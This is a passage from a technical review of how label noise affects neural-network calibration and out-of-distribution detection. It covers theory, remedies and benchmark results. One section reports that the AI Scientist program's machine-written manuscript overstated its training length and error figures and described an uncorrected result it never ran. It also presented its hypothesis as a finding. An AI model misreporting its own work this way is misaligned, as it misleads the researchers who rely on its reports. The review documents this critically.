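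A Gaussian process also predicts from similarity, and calculates how uncertain each prediction is. Bontempelli and colleagues use one for each class, with a score of 1 for training examples recorded as that class and 0 for the rest. Let y be the list of these scores, k(x) the list of similarities between x and each training example, S the table of similarities among the training examples, I the identity matrix and ρ a smoothing parameter that allows for noise. The predicted score at x then has

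mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (S + ρ²I)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (S + ρ²I)⁻¹ k(x) + ρ²

and the probability that x belongs to the class is Φ(μ(x)/σ(x)), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z.

The mean is a weighted combination of the recorded scores. The variance is k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, minus the uncertainty that nearby examples remove. Far from the data, every similarity in k(x) is near zero, so the mean approaches 0, the variance approaches its starting level and the probability approaches Φ(0) = 0.5. This happens for every class, so each gets an equal share when the learner combines them. With a single training example and almost no smoothing, the probability of that example's class is 0.97 at 1 unit away, 0.78 at 2 units, 0.55 at 4 and 0.50 at 6.

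The variance formula for a Gaussian process doesn't contain the labels y, so wrong labels affect only the mean and cannot make the process less uncertain about distant inputs. This made Gaussian processes attractive for a learner that has to decide when to ask its user. However, the variance also does not rise where the recorded labels contradict one another.

### What label noise adds

In the theorem for ReLU networks, confidence approaches 1 far from the training data whether the labels are clean or noisy. Noise can still affect which class wins, because wrong labels at the edge of the data can change the slopes there, which determine the winner. Noise might also make the slopes steeper, so that confidence rises faster. If the assistant's lead grew by 1 per kilometre instead of 0.5, its confidence would reach 0.993 after 5 kilometres instead of 10.

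*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) proves something similar for a simple network that predicts a number from a single input. It studies the network with the smallest weights among those that fit every noisy label. At either end of the data, this network behaves much like a straight line through the last two training points. If those points are 0.1 apart and noise makes their labels differ by 1, the slope is 10, and if they are 0.01 apart, the slope is 100. Noise does much less damage when the inputs are evenly spaced, because no two are very close together.

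A Gaussian process can also overshoot in this way, though only for a limited distance. Suppose two "university" readings are 0.2 units apart and the user mislabels the inner one. With almost no smoothing, the mean rises from 0 to 1 over that short gap and keeps rising past the outer reading. At 5.8 units past the outer reading, the probability of "university" is 0.65, compared with 0.51 if both labels are correct. Two units further out, it is back to 0.51. Setting ρ² to 0.1 almost removes the effect, even at 5.8 units.

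For classifiers with many inputs, the evidence on steepness is indirect and conflicting. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained image networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. They measured the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its input. The constant rose with label noise as long as the network could fit the wrong labels, and then fell. The fall makes sense because a network that cannot memorise random labels does best with a flat function, which gives the same output for every input.

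In contrast, Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, finds that steepness falls steadily as uniform label noise increases. The results may differ because the two works measure different things. Luo tracks an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, calculated by multiplying together a limit for each layer, whereas Khromov and Singh rely mainly on the steepest slope they find at training images. In one large network, they found that the upper limit exceeded this slope by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the limit may be a poor guide to the network's real behaviour.

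Neither work compares the confidence of networks trained on clean labels with that of networks trained on noisy ones far from the training data. It is therefore still a hypothesis that label noise makes networks more confident there by making them steeper. Noise could also have the opposite effect if training stops early, since a network that matches the frequencies of the noisy labels has smaller gaps between its class scores.

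Label noise can also shift the confidence level a network returns to far from its training data, if the network reverts to label frequencies as Kang and colleagues describe. Suppose the student from earlier spends 40% of his half hours at home, 30% at the university and 30% elsewhere, and reports 30% of the "elsewhere" ones as "university". The recorded shares are then 40%, 39% and 21%. Far from the training data, the network would give too little probability to "elsewhere", which is the correct answer for most new places.

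### Remedies aimed at distance

Hein and colleagues propose training a classifier to have low confidence on images that certainly belong to none of its classes. They make these noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring the contrast. In their first method, CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss increases with the classifier's highest class probability on them. Their second method, ACET, changes the pixel values of each noise image by up to 0.3 to make the classifier as confident as possible, then applies the same penalty to the altered image.

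The table shows mean confidence for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes make 0.1 the lowest possible value.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

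Neither method made the classifier less accurate. The error rate was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. Both methods helped greatly with house numbers but not at all with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training pictures. The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

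Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the network itself by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Earlier researchers had tried this, but the score of their extra class grew in proportion to distance like all the others, so it might not win. In the new method, called PreLoad, the extra class's score is

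z = w · G(x)² + b

where G(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final scores, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary scores are linear in G(x), so the squared features eventually outgrow them. If the features grow in proportion to distance t, an ordinary class might score 5t and the extra class 0.1t², in which case the extra class leads once t exceeds 50. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1 in any network with this extra class. In a ReLU network, the extra class wins in almost every direction.

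One test of PreLoad used random images multiplied by 10,000, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. PreLoad accepted none of the distant images as familiar. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted them all, as did a network trained to have low confidence on 300,000 unrelated pictures, which shows that training on unfamiliar examples does not necessarily help with images far from the training data. On more realistic unfamiliar images, PreLoad wrongly accepted 6.0% and the ordinary network 51.1%. But an extra class without the squared features did about as well as PreLoad, at 5.7%, so the training pictures probably account for most of that improvement.

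Other remedies make predictions depend more on distance from the training data or on the model's uncertainty. Dey and colleagues replace the fixed probabilities in a forest's boxes and the linear formulas in a ReLU network's regions with bell curves centred on the training data. They add a small constant to each class's curve, so that far from the data the constants dominate and the probabilities return to the class frequencies in the training set. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combined confidence falls with distance.

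*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence far from the training data mainly to ordinary training, which settles on a single set of weights and ignores the uncertainty about them. A Bayesian network instead averages over many plausible sets. However, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that in simple Bayesian networks, the score and its uncertainty both grow in proportion to distance from the data. Confidence depends on their ratio, so it levels off below 1, but not necessarily at the level of an uninformed guess. Adding an infinite set of features corrects this.

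Layer normalisation is a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however distant the input. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. As predicted, small networks trained on simple curves continued the local trend indefinitely without the step and levelled off with it. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights that fit the data equally well can give outputs of any size.

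Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have bounded outputs if they apply normalisation just before producing the output. Normalisation inside the network is not enough, because each layer adds its result to a running total that can carry large values past the normalised parts. They trained transformers to infer a formula from examples in the prompt, using coefficients between −1 and 1. When they widened the range to −10 to 10, the mean squared error on straight lines rose from 0.000009 to 27. As inputs moved beyond the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, whatever the correct answer was. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had no such bound, but its errors still grew sharply.

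The models in these experiments predict numbers, so the experiments don't measure confidence directly. Rashid and colleagues note that bounding a classifier's scores keeps its confidence from tending to 1, but the bound needn't make confidence low. In a two-class problem, if the bound allows one class's score to exceed the other's by 10, confidence can still be 0.99995.

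## Experiments that corrupt labels and measure confidence

To measure the effect of label noise on confidence, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, and train a learner on the result. They compare the learner's confidence with its accuracy on new examples of the same kind. According to the theory, the learner should be under-confident if training stops early and over-confident if training continues until it fits every label. Published experiments have found both under-confidence and over-confidence, but they also differ in the length of training and in which labels were counted as correct.

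### A text classifier with up to 40% wrong labels

Khan and Misri published the newest experiment in November 2026. Their text classifier, Laya, reads a message and a question with fixed answer options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages to fit chosen answers. Khan and Misri kept a message only if a second reading, done without seeing the intended answer, led to the same option. They then replaced about 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers with another option picked at random, trained a fresh copy of Laya on each version, and tested each copy on 1,065 other messages with unaltered labels.

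| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair noise | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

Confidence fell much faster than accuracy. With 10% noise, accuracy dropped by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, but mean confidence dropped by 11 points. Accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the wrong labels did no harm.

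The last row of the table gives results for a form of class-conditional noise. For each correct option, Khan and Misri found the wrong option that models trained on clean labels gave the most probability, and used it whenever they corrupted that label. They relabelled many questions about logging in, for example, as questions about passwords. This reduced accuracy more than twice as much as symmetric noise at the same rate, but mean confidence was almost the same, at 72% compared with 71% for symmetric noise. The model was less under-confident only because it made more mistakes. Khan and Misri chose the pairs by looking at the test messages, which may have exaggerated the loss of accuracy.

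Khan and Misri trained four models on the full set of clean labels but only one for each kind and level of noise, so the individual figures could shift with another random seed. But under-confidence grew steadily over three levels of symmetric noise, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the effect. They also trained for only four passes through the data and did not test what happens when Laya fits all its noisy labels.

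A more serious problem is that Laya's training program adjusts confidence before it finishes. It holds back a tenth of the training messages and chooses temperatures, the constants that divide the scores, to fit their labels. In the noisy runs, those labels were as corrupt as the rest. A correct answer counted as a mistake whenever the recorded label was wrong, which favoured temperatures that lowered confidence. This step alone could have produced much of the under-confidence, and Khan and Misri point out that their runs cannot separate its effect from that of training on wrong labels.

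### Under-confidence on photographs

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had found under-confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 30% label noise and without any such correction. Accuracy on 5,000 held-back images with clean labels peaked at training pass 61 when the training labels were noisy and at pass 172 when they were clean.

Those two stopping points differ in learning rate as well as length of training. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's weights, fell to a fifth of its previous value after each of passes 60, 120 and 160. The network with noisy labels reached its peak one pass after the first reduction, and the one with clean labels reached its peak after the last. Smaller steps usually let a network fit its training labels more closely, so this schedule may have widened the difference in confidence.

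In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels in half of the classes and left the other half clean. On test images from the noisy classes, the network had a mean confidence of 0.627 and an accuracy of 0.689. On test images from the clean classes, its mean confidence was 0.781 and its accuracy 0.768. The network was thus under-confident by 0.062 on the noisy classes and over-confident by 0.013 on the clean ones, so Zhao and colleagues proposed a separate correction for each class.

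The same kind of network can also be badly over-confident. When Zhao and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from half of the classes, instead of corrupting labels, mean confidence on those classes was 0.728 but accuracy was only 0.396. Wrong labels also reduce accuracy, but in these experiments they shifted the difference between confidence and accuracy in the opposite direction.

Confidence also changes during training. When a ResNet-18, a standard image network, learns CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% symmetric noise, its confidence is at first far below its accuracy. The gap is largest just as the network begins to fit the wrong labels, and is larger with 40% noise than with 20%. This comparison measures confidence by how unevenly the network spreads its probability over all 100 classes, not by the top probability alone. By the end of training, when judged against the clean labels,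 the network is over-confident on the mislabelled training images and under-confident on the correctly labelled ones. On test images, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy is small.

This only partly fits the idea of two phases of training. The network becomes less under-confident as it fits more of the noise, but it does not become clearly over-confident on new images.

### Reports of over-confidence

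In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) encountered over-confidence while trying to estimate noise rates. A common method starts from an input whose clean label is certain. Suppose the phone assistant has a reading that can only come from home, and 20% of "home" labels are wrong. A network that matched the noisy frequencies would give "home" a probability of 0.8, so the estimated noise rate would be 20%. If the network gives 0.97 instead, the estimate is only 3%.

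To demonstrate the problem, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with three clusters of points, one for each class. Class-conditional noise limits how extreme the noisy probabilities can be, just as 0.8 is the limit for "home" in the example. The network's predictions often went beyond those limits. The network was also clearly more over-confident than one trained on clean labels, although the evidence is a plot of the predictions, with no calibration figures.

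*Unveiling the Impact of Label Noise on Model Calibration in Deep Learning*, a manuscript with no human author, makes a broader claim. The AI Scientist, a program that the company Sakana AI and university researchers built on language models, came up with the idea, wrote and ran the code, and wrote the text. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) included the manuscript, and Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) reprinted it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* with corrections by the program's developers.

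The program trained image networks on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with 10% to 50% of the training labels wrong. Some runs used symmetric noise, and others moved each corrupted label to the next class in the list, a simple kind of class-conditional noise. The manuscript reports that training lasted 100 passes and ECE reached 0.35, but the developers found that training had lasted only 20 or 30 passes and that the highest ECE in the plot was 0.23 or 0.24. The manuscript also describes results from a temperature correction that the program wrote but never ran.

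The developers tested the code that calculates ECE and found that it works, so the corrected peak is probably sound. But ECE doesn't distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, and the program left out its plots of accuracy against confidence, which would have shown the difference. The claim of over-confidence was a hypothesis in the research plan, and the abstract presents it as a finding in almost the same words. Yamada and colleagues submitted the manuscript to a workshop, where both reviewers rejected it, and one could not see how the experiments supported the claim.

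The results even hint at under-confidence. With next-class noise, ECE rose until 40% of the labels were wrong and then fell. A learner that matches the noisy label frequencies on unambiguous pictures has an ECE of 0.4 at 40% noise, as in the earlier ten-class example. At 50% noise, right and wrong labels are equally common, so its confidence and accuracy are both 0.5 and its ECE is 0. If a learner instead memorised every label and repeated the mistakes, its ECE would equal the noise rate and keep rising.

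Frequency matching doesn't explain all the results. It predicts that symmetric noise would produce an ECE at least as high as next-class noise, but the program measured a lower ECE for symmetric noise. The manuscript therefore leaves the direction of the error unresolved.

Better evidence of over-confidence comes from *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), which used real human mistakes. It trained networks on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, with majority-vote labels (9% wrong) and with the worst of each picture's three labels (40% wrong). Under ordinary training, confidence levelled off within a few dozen passes through the data. ECE on validation images was lowest early in training and then rose. It was also higher when more of the labels were wrong. Because confidence had already levelled off, the later calibration error is most likely over-confidence.

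The same work tested an alternative called RIC-SPO, which refines its predictions by reinforcement learning instead of imitating the labels. Its confidence rose slowly, so it was severely under-confident at first, with an ECE above 0.6, which was worse than ordinary training. Its confidence levelled off lower when the labels were noisier, and by the end of training its ECE was below that of ordinary training on all three sets of labels.

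### Clean and noisy test labels can give opposite answers

Zhang and colleagues judged their network against the probabilities of the noisy labels, whereas Khan and Misri used clean test labels. This difference alone can turn over-confidence into under-confidence. Suppose that 20% of readings from home are mislabelled, and the assistant predicts "home" for one of these readings from home with a confidence of 0.9. The recorded label for such a reading is "home" 80% of the time, so the assistant is over-confident by 0.1 about recorded labels. The clean label is always "home", so the assistant is under-confident by 0.1 about clean labels.

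Laya's results fit this pattern. With 20% symmetric noise, 83.5% of its answers were right. If the test labels had contained the same noise as the training labels, roughly 69% of its answers would have matched them. Its mean confidence was 71%, so it would have looked over-confident by about 2 or 3 points, whereas it was under-confident by 12 points on the clean labels. A similar calculation for the runs with 10% and 40% noise also gives over-confidence of about 3 points. This is roughly what one would expect from a program that adjusts its confidence to suit noisy labels.

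The reversal is larger in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which made no such adjustment. On the noisy half of the classes, the network classified 68.9% of the test images correctly, and it would have matched about 48% of the test labels if they had contained 30% noise. Its mean confidence of 0.627 was therefore about 0.14 too high for noisy labels and 0.06 too low for clean ones. The network may already have begun to fit individual wrong labels, or this kind of network may tend towards over-confidence, since it was also over-confident when trained on clean labels.

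The findings of Zhang and colleagues don't necessarily conflict with those of Khan and Misri, because the same network can be over-confident when measured against noisy labels and under-confident when measured against correct ones. Confidence should be compared with noisy labels to estimate a noise rate, but with correct labels to decide whether a phone assistant should rely on its own prediction.

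In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, expected calibration error (ECE) would also rise with label noise if the validation labels contained the same human errors as the training labels, even if the network's answers stayed the same.

### Does the stopping point explain the disagreement?

The table compares the experiments. It includes Olmin and Lindsten because their early-stopped network became less certain after training on noisy labels, although they did not calculate a signed gap.

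| Study | Data | Noise | End of training | Labels used for judging | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Misri | customer-service and similar messages | 10%, 20% and 40% symmetric; 20% confusable-pair | 4 passes | clean | under-confident by 5 to 24 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, all classes noisy | CIFAR-100 | 30% random | best clean validation accuracy, pass 61 | clean | under-confident |
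| Zhao and colleagues, half the classes noisy | CIFAR-100 | 30% random in those classes | "end of training" | clean | under-confident by 6 points on noisy classes, over-confident by 1 on clean ones |
| Olmin and Lindsten | points in two classes | 20% symmetric | early stopping | clean | less certain than with clean labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | points in three clusters | class-conditional | not given with the example | probabilities of noisy labels | over-confident |
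| Yamada and colleagues (machine-written study) | CIFAR-10, digits, clothing | 10–50% symmetric or next-class | 20 or 30 passes | clean | unknown, because only ECE is given |
| *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* | CIFAR-10 with human labels | 9% and 40% | well after the best ECE | validation labels | probably over-confident |

The stopping point may explain the pattern, but the comparison is weak because the experiments also differ in their data, networks, kinds of noise and test labels. Short training or early stopping goes with lower confidence, and the clearest case of over-confidence comes from a network trained well past its best point. Two of the three reports of over-confidence also provide little evidence about clean labels, since in one the network was tested against noisy labels and in the other the direction of the error was not measured.

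One result may even contradict the explanation. Zhao and colleagues say they took their figures for the half-noisy dataset at the end of training, which could mean after all 200 passes. If so, the network was still under-confident on the noisy classes long after it should have begun to fit their wrong labels. If Zhao and colleagues instead chose the version of the network with the best validation accuracy, as they did when all the classes were noisy, the result is another case of early stopping.

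Measurements within a single training run are more convincing, because the data and the network stay the same. In *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, ECE was lowest early in training, then rose while confidence stayed high. In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the signed gap began well below zero and ended close to it. Both changes match the direction theory predicts, but neither run is known to show a network going from clear under-confidence to clear over-confidence on clean labels.

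Falling accuracy could produce part of this change. Feng and colleagues trained networks for a long time on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that test accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, even when they built the exact noise rates into the training loss. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while mean confidence stays at 0.7, the network goes from under-confident by 0.1 to over-confident by 0.1.

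Long training can damage calibration even when the labels are clean. Khan and Misri trained Laya on 143 correctly labelled messages for 54 passes instead of 4, and ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 messages and 20 passes, it rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. Accuracy went up by 1.9 points in both cases, which could be chance. Long training may therefore account for some of the over-confidence attributed to label noise.

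### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains the same network on clean and on corrupted labels and tracks both confidence and accuracy on clean test labels from the first pass until the network fits every training label. Olmin and Lindsten came close with their networks for handwritten digits, which fitted nearly all the noisy labels, but they tracked accuracy and did not record mean confidence.

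Olmin and Lindsten also trained networks with mean absolute error, a loss function that in theory tolerates symmetric noise. Networks that started from random weights kept a high test accuracy and did not fit the wrong labels. But when training started from the weights of a network that had already memorised the noise, the same loss function led to overfitting and a lower training loss. The randomly initialised networks had apparently reached a solution with a higher training loss that generalised better. So the number of passes through the training data is a bad measure on its own of how far training has gone, and a proper comparison would also record the share of wrong labels that each network has fitted.

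Such an experiment would have to avoid the correction step that complicates Laya's results, or at least fit its temperatures on clean labels. It would need several random seeds and the same learning-rate schedule in every run. It would also need a second set of test labels with the same noise as the training labels, so that results on the two sets could be compared directly.

The signed gaps could then separate the effect of label noise from that of ordinary long training. If, after full fitting, the gap were +0.10 with clean labels and +0.35 with 30% noise, the noise would account for 0.25 of the over-confidence and long training for the other 0.10. If the noisy network had a gap of −0.25 earlier in training, the stopping point would explain why one experiment finds under-confidence and another over-confidence. If the gap stayed negative until the network had fitted every wrong label, this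 explanation would fail for that network, and the over-confident results would need another cause.

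## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar inputs after noisy training

Those experiments tested learners on new examples of a familiar kind. A phone assistant also has to detect when its user is somewhere new. Researchers have studied this ability mostly with images. They train a classifier, use it to compute a score for each new image, and treat images with low scores as out-of-distribution. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. A good score is higher for familiar images, meaning new pictures from the training classes, than for pictures of anything else.

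The usual measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If two familiar images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC.

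### A benchmark of 396 classifiers

For their 2024 benchmark, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (once with its 100 classes and once with 20 broader ones) and on clothing photographs from shopping websites. Each of these four datasets had clean labels, and together they had six more sets of labels with real mistakes, at rates from 9% to 40%. Crowd workers made the mistakes in the CIFAR labels, and the noisy clothing labels came from keywords in the text around each picture.

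For each of the six, the researchers generated two artificial versions with the same noise rate, one with symmetric noise and one with class-conditional noise that had the same transition matrix as the real mistakes. This made 22 sets of labels. They trained three networks on each set, with three random seeds and two stopping points, for a total of 396 classifiers.

They applied 20 detection methods to every classifier, using seven collections of unfamiliar images, including handwritten digits, satellite photographs and pictures of food. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by over 5%. The table gives the AUROC of the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for each of four methods. The last three methods measure distance, as explained below.

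| Score | Clean labels | 9% human mistakes | 40% human mistakes | 40% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.892 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.880 |

Confidence was less reliable for recognising unfamiliar inputs when there were more classes. On CIFAR-100 with all 100 classes, its best AUROC was 0.799 with clean labels and 0.709 with 40% of labels wrong through human error.

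### Mistakes that resemble unfamiliar images

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for the familiar images a classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. Confidence usually separated the correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones fairly well. For the misclassified images, the median AUROC was about 0.5, so confidence was no better than guessing at telling them from unfamiliar images. This was true of both accurate and inaccurate classifiers.

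The overall AUROC is an average of the two figures, weighted by accuracy:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct images + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for misclassified images

Suppose the two figures are 0.9 and 0.5. A classifier with 95% accuracy then has an overall AUROC of 0.88, and one with 60% accuracy has 0.74. Label noise can therefore lower AUROC just by causing more mistakes. The same arithmetic may explain why earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Those classifiers made fewer mistakes that could be confused with unfamiliar images, but were not necessarily better at telling mistakes and unfamiliar images apart.

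Most of the other methods had the same weakness. Only four of the 20 had a median AUROC of at least 0.6 on misclassified images, and the rest had medians of 0.55 or lower. Sixteen were better at separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones than at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

This confusion is partly harmless for the phone assistant, which should ask its user for a label both when it is likely to be wrong and when she is somewhere new. But it can ask only a few questions a day. If ambiguous readings from the edge of campus have a confidence of 0.5 and readings from the new gym have 0.6, the assistant will use all its questions on the campus readings.

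### Why symmetric noise did the most harm

At a given noise rate, classifiers trained with the three kinds of noise were about equally accurate. Detection suffered most from symmetric noise and least from real mistakes, though not for every method, as the Mahalanobis row in the table shows.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest an explanation based on where the mistakes fall. Human mistakes cluster on certain classes and on ambiguous pictures, so a network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident about the rest. Symmetric noise has no such pattern, so the network becomes less confident about all familiar images, and their scores move down towards those of unfamiliar ones. The researchers illustrate this with scores from networks trained on the clothing photographs but didn't test the explanation separately. It does fit other experiments that found under-confidence on familiar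 inputs.

Suppose a classifier accepts an image as familiar when its confidence is above a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. After training on clean labels, the threshold might be 0.8, and the classifier would reject an unfamiliar image, such as a house number, with a confidence of 0.6. If symmetric label noise lowers confidence on familiar images, the threshold might have to drop to 0.5, and the classifier would then accept the same house number even though its confidence is still 0.6. A classifier can therefore start to accept unfamiliar inputs without becoming more confident about them.

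If the phone assistant kept its threshold at 0.8, it would still ask about the gym, but also about many familiar places. Label noise of this kind makes the assistant fail to ask about unfamiliar places only if someone lowers the threshold to reduce the number of questions. The failure has a different cause in the theorem about ReLU networks, where confidence itself rises as inputs move arbitrarily far from the training data.

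### Distance, early stopping and temperature

The methods that coped best with label noise measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes before its class scores. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the closest training images. Mahalanobis distance fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures the distance to the nearest distribution, allowing for its shape. GRAM records which features tend to occur together at several depths in the network, and checks whether a new image falls outside the range seen in training.

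Only five methods reached an AUROC of 0.9 on any noisy training set: these three, a version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers, and VIM, which combines the class scores with a measure of how unusual the features are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues think distance helps because it depends more on what an image looks like and less on the classifier's prediction, which may well be wrong.

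Some of these methods depend heavily on the network, however, which the table of best results does not show. GRAM and the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance did best on a ResNet-18, but on the other two networks their AUROC was often below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

Mahalanobis distance also needs labels, because it fits a distribution to each class. It worked better with all the noisy training labels than with a much smaller set of clean ones, so for this method the number of examples mattered more than correct labels. GRAM did slightly better with the smaller clean set.

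Early stopping improved detection for almost all the methods. Stopping early on noisy labels tends to leave a network under-confident, but lower confidence does not reduce AUROC if the order of the scores improves. A possible drawback is that, with early stopping, AUROC sometimes fell faster for each point of accuracy lost to label noise.

Temperature scaling made detection worse when the researchers chose the temperature to fit the labels of familiar validation images. They chose it to give realistic probabilities for familiar images, without considering unfamiliar ones. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can also change which of two images gets the higher confidence.

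For example, suppose a network scores a familiar picture 1 higher for "cat" than for "dog", with the other classes far behind, and scores an unfamiliar picture 2.5 higher for one class than for each of nine others. Its confidence is 0.73 on the familiar picture and 0.58 on the unfamiliar one, which is the right order. An under-confident network needs a temperature below 1, but a temperature of 0.5 raises these confidences to 0.88 and 0.94, so the unfamiliar picture now ranks higher. Choosing the temperature by how well it separated familiar from unfamiliar validation images avoided this harm, but the gain over plain confidence was too small to matter in practice.

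### Pretrained networks and finer distinctions

Few people now train an image classifier from scratch, and unfamiliar inputs are often much closer to the training data than a satellite photograph is to a picture of a cat. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore ran a second test with networks already trained on ImageNet. They trained these networks further on photographs of half the bird species in one collection or half the aircraft types in another, with symmetric noise added to the labels. The unfamiliar images showed the remaining species or aircraft types, grouped into three levels of difficulty.

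Detection was harder with more label noise and also when the classes were more similar. As noise increased, AUROC moved towards 0.5, both overall and for misclassified images. All 20 methods were poor at distinguishing the classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar images, including the distance-based methods that had done somewhat better at this in the main benchmark. Pretraining did not solve the problem, and distance-based methods may have an advantage only on images that look very different from the training data.

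### What later experiments found

Later experiments on images have mostly shown the same pattern. In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and set each method's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that also passed, averaged over six collections, so lower is better.

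| Method | Clean | 10% symmetric | 30% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 40% human mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 56.4 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 76.1 | 60.2 |
| SNN (nearest neighbours) | 22.6 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 66.0 | 30.9 |
| Nearest neighbours after noise correction | 18.3 | 18.5 | 23.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| NOODLE | 14.4 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 27.9 |

The first two methods use networks trained in the ordinary way. Distance again did better than confidence, but much of its advantage disappeared at 50% noise. Plots of the features suggest that this happens because the clusters for different classes spread out and mix as the noise rate rises. Human mistakes again did less harm than symmetric noise. SNN let through fewer unfamiliar images with 40% human mistakes than with 10% symmetric noise.

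The third method corrects the training loss with an estimated transition matrix. This helped greatly with symmetric noise, but with human mistakes it did worse than ordinary training with SNN, perhaps because a transition matrix doesn't account for which pictures are ambiguous.

Al Azad and Ibrahim's new method, NOODLE, adds a penalty to preserve the clusters. The penalty keeps the features of each batch close to a small number of shared directions. The figures for NOODLE come from its best-performing variant, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Two of the other methods compared accept at least 98% of unfamiliar images as familiar even when trained on clean labels, so NOODLE's lead over those two is weak evidence that it works well.

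Training methods designed for wrong labels do not reliably preserve a model's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these methods in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, RRL was slightly more accurate than UNICON (93.9% against 93.7%). But in detecting images very different from the training data, RRL had an AUROC of 0.511, barely better than guessing, while UNICON had 0.929.

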